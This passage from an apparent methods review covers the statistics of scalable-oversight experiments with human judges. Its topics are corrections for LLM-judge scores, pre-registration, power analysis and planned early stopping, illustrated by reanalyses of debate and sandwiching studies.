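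Some questions about debate concern human psychology and need human judges. Recchia and colleagues, citing Irving and Askell (2019), note that human cognitive biases make it uncertain whether truthful arguments will have an advantage in practice. Models also have biases, but these may differ from human ones.

### Combining a few human ratings with many model ratings

Researchers can also use model ratings without treating them as human ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model rate every item and people rate a random subset. The human ratings show how far the model is off, and researchers use that to correct its average:

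corrected average = model's average over all items + average of (human rating − model rating) over the subset

Suppose a model gives 1,000 written explanations an average score of 3.6 out of 5, and people score 30 of them an average of 0.2 lower than the model does. The corrected average is 3.4. The standard error accounts for the uncertainty in the 0.2, which is estimated from only 30 items. A refinement gives the model's contribution a weight between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 if the model is uninformative.

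Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built this correction into nine common significance tests and released them as a Python package, evalstats. In one demonstration, six language models scored each of 860 real student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a subset of 30 essays per topic, the averages agreed with human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call values above 0.6 "substantial".

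A test on the raw model scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), although trained people's ratings of all 860 essays showed none (p = 0.47). The corrected test gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the human-rated subset 300 times, the corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of the draws, about the rate expected if the topics do not differ.

Raw model scores can produce false positives even when the model agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. For right-or-wrong scores, higher kappa reduced the risk, but with a kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate could still be about 37%. Agreement measures how closely two sets of scores match overall, but a comparison between arms is biased if the model's errors favour one arm. A model that overrates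 long answers, for example, will favour the arm with longer answers, and with thousands of ratings even a slight bias becomes statistically significant.

The gain from the correction depends on ρ, the correlation between human and model ratings of the same items. With n human ratings and N items in total, the human ratings are worth

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In the essay example, ρ² was 0.42 and there were about 215 essays per topic, so 30 human ratings were worth about 47. They would be worth 62 if ρ² were 0.6 and 36 if it were 0.2. Rating many more essays with the same models would not help much, because the 30 human ratings would be worth only about 52 even with an unlimited number of essays (own arithmetic).

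The gain shrinks when the model predicts human ratings poorly, because the correction becomes noisy. If the model tracks human ratings closely, the differences between the two vary little, and 30 of them are enough to estimate the average difference precisely. If the model's ratings are unrelated to the human ones, the differences vary at least as much as the human ratings do, so the model adds nothing and the effective sample size is still 30. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the model at all below about 0.2. Researchers also need to choose the human-rated items at random, collect at least 30 per condition, and adjust the model's instructions on separate data.

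### How much the correction could save in a debate experiment

A debate experiment measures whether a particular judge picks the right answer, which is harder to predict than the quality of an essay. A model that reads the same debate can at best predict how often people get that question right. It cannot predict that judge's skill or the randomness in a single judgment.

Suppose accuracy is 60%, and the standard deviation across questions is 12 points for general difficulty and 15 points for the protocol's effect. Questions then account for about 15% of the variance in single judgments. Even a perfect predictor of each question's accuracy would have a ρ² of only about 0.15, below Arawjo's threshold (own arithmetic).

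If a model judged 5,000 debates per arm, about 331 human judgments would give the same precision as 385 without the model's ratings. At a ρ² of 0.42, 231 would be enough (own arithmetic). Having five people judge each debate and averaging their answers would raise ρ², but each human-rated debate would then cost five times as much. With a perfect predictor and unlimited model ratings, the study would need exactly a fifth as many human-rated debates, so the total cost of human judgments would stay the same.

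A model that simulates participants but is given only their condition makes the same prediction for everyone in that condition. Its predictions cannot track differences between individuals, so the corrected estimate reduces to the estimate from the human data alone. Arawjo suggests that giving the model a real person's profile might help, but says this would need separate validation.

The method suits outcomes that people and models can both rate from the same text. Khan and colleagues, for example, selected judges partly by the quality of their written explanations. A team comparing such explanations between protocols could have a model score all of them and people score a random sample. Whether this saves money depends on the price of a human rating. In the essay example, the model added the equivalent of 17 human ratings per condition, which would cost about $17 at the crowdworkers' price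 with overheads and about $275 at the law students' (own arithmetic). These figures don't account for the cost of building and checking the model judge.

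## Pre-registration, planned stopping and departures from the plan

Once a team has settled its sample and budget, it can pre-register the study before recruiting anyone. A pre-registration is a dated public record of the study's hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis, usually kept in an online archive such as the Open Science Framework. Readers can later compare the paper with the record to see which choices the team made before it had data.

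### What the plan has to fix

If the plan leaves a choice open, the team can make it after seeing which option gives the better result. The table shows possible plan entries for a hypothetical study comparing debate with consultancy, in which each judge makes one judgment and accuracy under consultancy is about 50%.

| Item | Example entry | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | A judgment is correct if the judge gives the right answer more than 50%, and half-correct at exactly 50% | Switching to confidence or average probability |
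| Comparison | Accuracy after debate minus accuracy after consultancy, two-sided test at 0.05 | Before-and-after tests within one arm, or a one-sided test |
| Exclusions | Judges who average under two minutes per question or miss more than three comprehension questions, all replaced | Cut-offs that happen to help one arm |
| Sample size | 428 usable judges per arm | Recruiting a few more after a near miss |
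| Model | Test of two proportions | Trying several models and keeping one |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after the last judge | Testing after every batch |
| Reading of a null result | "No worthwhile effect" if the 90% interval lies within 10 points of zero, otherwise "cannot tell" | Reporting any null result as "no effect" |

Recchia and colleagues registered the exclusion rule in the table for the first of their two studies and the half-correct rule for the second. If a tenth of the judges in an arm finish at exactly 50%, the half-correct rule raises that arm's accuracy by 5 points compared with a rule that counts them as wrong (own arithmetic).

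A vague entry in a registration leaves researchers nearly as much freedom as a missing one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists its departures from a registration that planned for 400 participants. The plan was to exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but it specified neither check. In the study, the researchers used the comprehension check to turn people away at the start, and they also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words per minute. They paid a smaller bonus than planned, split one hypothesis in two and dropped the hypothesis that human and model judges differ. They also reported average shifts in probability instead of the planned odds ratios.

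The smaller bonus, which the paper attributes to the budget, is unlikely to have favoured a particular result. The speed limit and the change of statistic deserve more scrutiny, because researchers can make such choices after seeing the results. Because the paper lists its departures from the plan, readers can ask for the planned analysis.

### Registration adds no power

Registration limits selective reporting, because a team cannot test several outcomes and then present whichever is significant as its main result. It does not change a study's chance of detecting a real difference. Small registered studies are therefore likely to report more null results than small unregistered ones, and most of those null results will be uninformative.

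A power analysis is also easier to trust when its date is on record. Carro and colleagues describe one in their account of the human experiments but mention no registration there, so readers have to trust that the target of 200 participants was set before the data were collected.

### An early study without a registered exclusion rule

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable AI assistant by talking to it. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers many specialised subjects, and five others answered QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit per question. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

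| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result for the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these figures, which come from four of the five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person per task who had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This was sound because a sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model. But they chose whom to exclude using the same answers that formed the baseline, and they acknowledged that the exclusion created "a real but unavoidable selection effect".

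A registered rule could have dealt with this by screening people on separate questions before the experiment. The exclusion probably did not create the result. If the two excluded people had gained nothing from the assistant, the average gains would still have been about 15 and 23 points, instead of 18 and 28 (own arithmetic).

The 10-point lead over the model alone is less certain. If the four judgments on each question counted as one observation, the interval for that lead would run from about 1 to 18 points on both tasks (own arithmetic). Even then, the interval would apply only to the four people who did each task.

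Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts, along with those of a replication that used a stronger model. In the original study, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they answered wrongly (p = 0.013). In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). Neither set of transcripts showed this pattern on QuALITY. From these counts, they suggested that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

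This reanalysis was exploratory, and it calculated p-values as if about 400 answers from four people were independent. People may also ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern without any deference. The pattern's recurrence in a second dataset is better evidence for it than either p-value, but does not show whether deference or question difficulty caused it. Recchia and colleagues later ran a registered experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge.

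### The first study by Recchia and colleagues

Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model answered three of the four correctly. Recchia and colleagues registered eight hypotheses, including that people using the model would beat the model alone and that seeing its arguments for both answers would help.

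They reported 85% power to detect an effect of d = 0.2 on one test, which compared the accuracy of people using the model with the model's own 75%. Here d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, so the expected difference is d × √n standard errors from zero, or 0.2 × √192 = 2.77. The test's threshold then determines the power (own arithmetic):

- A two-sided test needs 1.96 standard errors. The expected result lies 0.81 beyond that, which gives 79% power.
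- A one-sided test needs 1.645. The expected result lies 1.13 beyond that, which gives 87% power.

The claim of 85% power therefore fits a one-sided test, which would have needed about 180 participants, compared with about 225 for a two-sided test. The distinction mattered because participants scored 71%, significantly worse than the model (two-sided p = 0.007), and a one-sided test of the registered prediction could only have shown that no gain appeared.

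The published figures imply that participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so d = 0.2 corresponds to a difference of about 4 points (own calculation). The study was designed to detect a gain of that size over the model, but participants scored 4 points lower than the model.

The study did not state its power to compare the protocols. Participants who saw the arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time (interval 69% to 77%), and those who did not were right 69% of the time (65% to 73%). The difference of 4 points has an interval of about −2 to +10, so a useful gain is still possible. With 96 participants per arm, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points. Detecting 4 points would take about 390 per arm, and the study had about a 28% chance of detecting a difference that small (own arithmetic).

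The registered test of this hypothesis was whether accuracy rose more from first to final answer when participants saw the arguments. The result was also far from significant (p = 0.43). Only the group without arguments did significantly worse than the model, but as in Bland and Altman's trials, this does not show that the groups differ.

### Departures and models that would not fit

Recchia and colleagues planned mixed-effects models with terms for participants and questions, plus numeracy, reasoning scores and question topic. The models for both accuracy hypotheses failed to converge, meaning the software found no stable solution. Two others gave a singular fit, in which the software typically estimates some of the variation between participants or questions as zero. Each person gave only four answers and each question received an average of four (own arithmetic), which left little data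 for estimating either kind of variation.

They therefore also reported simpler models without the extra terms. For the two accuracy hypotheses, only the simpler models gave a result, and these treat a person's answers as independent of one another. A team can prepare for this by listing in its plan the order in which it will drop terms. The registration of their second study included conditions for moving to simpler models.

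An appendix lists the other departures. The registered models nested participants within protocols, although nearly all of them also included protocol as a fixed effect. Recchia and colleagues called this a logical error, corrected it and reported that no result changed meaningfully. They had also planned to recruit people who had taken an earlier reasoning test and had no professional experience in law or medicine. After a 20-person pilot with heavy dropout, they admitted nearly anyone in the United Kingdom with a good record on the recruitment site. The registration had described this fallback in case too few people volunteered. Unaided accuracy was 55%, so the wider pool still knew little about the subject matter.

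### The questions the model got wrong

The most encouraging result of the first study was unplanned. On questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, participants who saw arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who did not (p < 0.001).

Each participant had one such question, so each arm had 96 judgments. Participants answered 72 of the 192 correctly, or 37.5%. An ordinary comparison of two proportions would give p < 0.001 only if the arms differed by about 23 points or more. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points on these questions, so the estimate is probably too high. A 23-point gain on a quarter of the questions would add nearly 6 points to overall accuracy, more than the 4-point difference the study observed (own arithmetic).

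Other results complicate this one. In 20 of the 72 correct judgments, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one beforehand. A registered secondary analysis also pointed the other way. Participants who saw both arguments had worse Brier scores (p = 0.006) and were less confident in the model's answer, which was usually right.

The body of the paper labels the finding exploratory, but the abstract reports it without the label. The peer-reviewed version condenses the whole experiment into "preliminary work", and only the longer version lists the eight hypotheses. A reader of a short conference paper may therefore need the registration to learn how many tests a team planned.

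### A second study with three hypotheses

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues cut the registered hypotheses to three, all comparing the same two groups. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were correct. Half also saw research questions that GPT-4 suggested for checking each answer. Base pay alone was $840 per person, or about $89,000 in total (own arithmetic).

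In simulation, the study had 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them (p = 0.19). The standard deviations of the participants' scores were only 6 and 4 points, and the interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +1 (own arithmetic). This null result is informative because it rules out a gain of more than about 1 point on these questions. If the effect varied between questions as much as in the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each arm, the interval for new questions would be about −8 to +5, which still excludes the gain the study was designed to detect (own arithmetic).

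Recchia and colleagues limited their conclusion to the simple protocols they tested. Experts had judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so better questions might have helped.

The choice of primary analysis affected the conclusion about one registered outcome, the change in the log-odds that a participant gave to the correct answer. The primary test compared the two groups' average changes and found no significant difference (p = 0.09). A registered secondary model of nearly the same data found that the suggestions did harm (p = 0.010). The estimates are almost equal, −0.17 and −0.16, but the standard errors are about 0.094 and 0.060 (own arithmetic). The secondary model lets participants differ in their overall level but not in how much they improved, which probably explains its smaller standard error. Because the plan named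 the primary test in advance, the researchers could not choose the more striking result as their main finding.

Recruitment ran in two registered waves; 67 people finished the first and 39 the second. Between the waves, the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They disclosed the change in incentives as a departure from the plan. In the first wave, the group with suggestions was less accurate (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), while in the second it was slightly more accurate (75% against 74%, p = 0.54). The difference between the groups shifted by 3 to 4 points from one wave to the next, with a p-value between about 0.07 and 0.17 depending on rounding (own arithmetic). Chance could explain that shift without any effect from the bonus.

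### Stopping early by plan

If a team tests its data at the halfway point and again at the end, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, a useless method will appear to work about 8% of the time. With five evenly spaced tests the figure is about 14%. In a group-sequential design, the team can still run interim tests, but it sets stricter thresholds in advance to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

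Two common versions are the Pocock design, which uses the same threshold at every look, and the O'Brien–Fleming design, which uses a very strict threshold at first and one close to 0.05 at the end. The table compares them for detecting a rise from 60% to 70% with 80% power and one interim look at the halfway point (own calculations from the standard thresholds).

| Design | Threshold at halfway | Threshold at the end | Maximum per arm | Average per arm if the gain is 10 points | Average per arm if there is no gain |
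|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | none | 0.05 | 353 | 353 | 353 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.005 | 0.048 | 356 | 319 | 355 |
| Pocock | 0.029 | 0.029 | 392 | 301 | 386 |

The O'Brien–Fleming design barely increases the maximum sample size, and it saves more data if the method works better than expected. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the study would stop at the halfway point about 92% of the time. But the study stops early only if the observed gain is at least 14 points, so an early result would overstate a true gain of 10 points (own arithmetic). Stopping early also leaves less data for other questions, such as whether the method helps when the adviser is wrong.

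Neither design saves much when the method is useless, which is when stopping early would help most. To stop early in that case, a team needs a futility rule, such as stopping if the observed gain at the halfway point is zero or less. This rule would end half of the studies of a useless method, and would wrongly end only about 2% of studies in which the true gain was 10 points. Stopping early makes a null result less informative, because with 178 judgments per arm an observed gain of zero has an interval of about −10 to +10 points (own arithmetic).

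Recchia and colleagues' second study ran in two waves, so it could have used a registered futility rule. The first wave's results pointed to harm from the suggestions, and the interval of about −5 to 0 already excluded a worthwhile gain. Stopping there would have saved at least $33,500 in pay for the second wave. A rule that allowed a claim of harm after the first wave would have been riskier, because the combined data did not confirm the difference. The first wave's p-value of 0.027 would have passed a Pocock threshold but not an O'Brien–Fleming one (own arithmetic, using the thresholds for a halfway look).

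In an oversight study, the halfway point must come when half of the statistical information has been collected, so each stage needs new questions as well as new judges.

### Review before the data exist

In a Registered Report, a journal's reviewers assess the research question and methods before the team collects data. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the results whether or not they are significant, provided the team follows the plan. An ordinary pre-registration has no reviewers, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the analysis. A reviewer could have spotted the faulty nesting in Recchia and colleagues' first plan, or asked about the power of the comparison between protocols.

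The format adds time and often requires a larger sample. Some journals require 90% or 95% power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% then takes about 515 or 640 judgments per arm instead of 385. At the cost per judgment in Recchia and colleagues' first study, including overheads, the whole study would cost about £4,700 or £5,800 instead of £3,500 (own arithmetic).

The months of review are a greater burden in AI research, because the AI advisers may be out of date by the time data collection starts. A team can reduce the problem by generating all the debates in advance and submitting the transcripts with the plan. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were as accurate with finished debates as with interactive ones, so debate studies may lose little by doing this, but live consultancy would be harder to generate in advance.

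### Room to explore

Some researchers object that a young field needs freedom to change course. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment worked out useful tactics that nobody could have registered beforehand, such as asking the assistant for a quotation they could check, or resetting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues later taught several of these tactics to their own participants. Khan and colleagues likewise revised their prompts over seven pilots before the final test. A team that had to fix its protocol on the first day would have tested a worse one.

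Registration does not prevent any of this, because a team can explore first and register only the final test, or register one comparison and label everything else exploratory. Recchia and colleagues put confirmation bias in their title, but most of their evidence for it came from exploratory analyses. Participants in both groups grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the answers online, even when it was wrong. The registered hypotheses concerned only the difference between the groups.

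Labels are less useful when a result depends on a cut-off that the researchers could have set elsewhere. Carro and colleagues examined whether judges with low initial confidence gained more from debate. They split the judges by confidence at the median, at 50 and at 70, and reported all three splits. The less confident judges gained about 4 to 5 points more in each split, but none of the differences was significant (all p > 0.15). If they had reported only the best split, readers could not have known about the others. A follow-up could register one cut-off and test it on new judges.

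The same step would settle whether arguments for both sides help when the model is wrong. If the true gain on such questions is 10 points, a registered study would need about 364 judgments of them per arm. With one such question per person, as before, that means 728 participants and about £13,200 in pay (own arithmetic). Giving each person more such questions would be cheaper, but participants would then see the model make mistakes more often and might trust it less for that reason alone.
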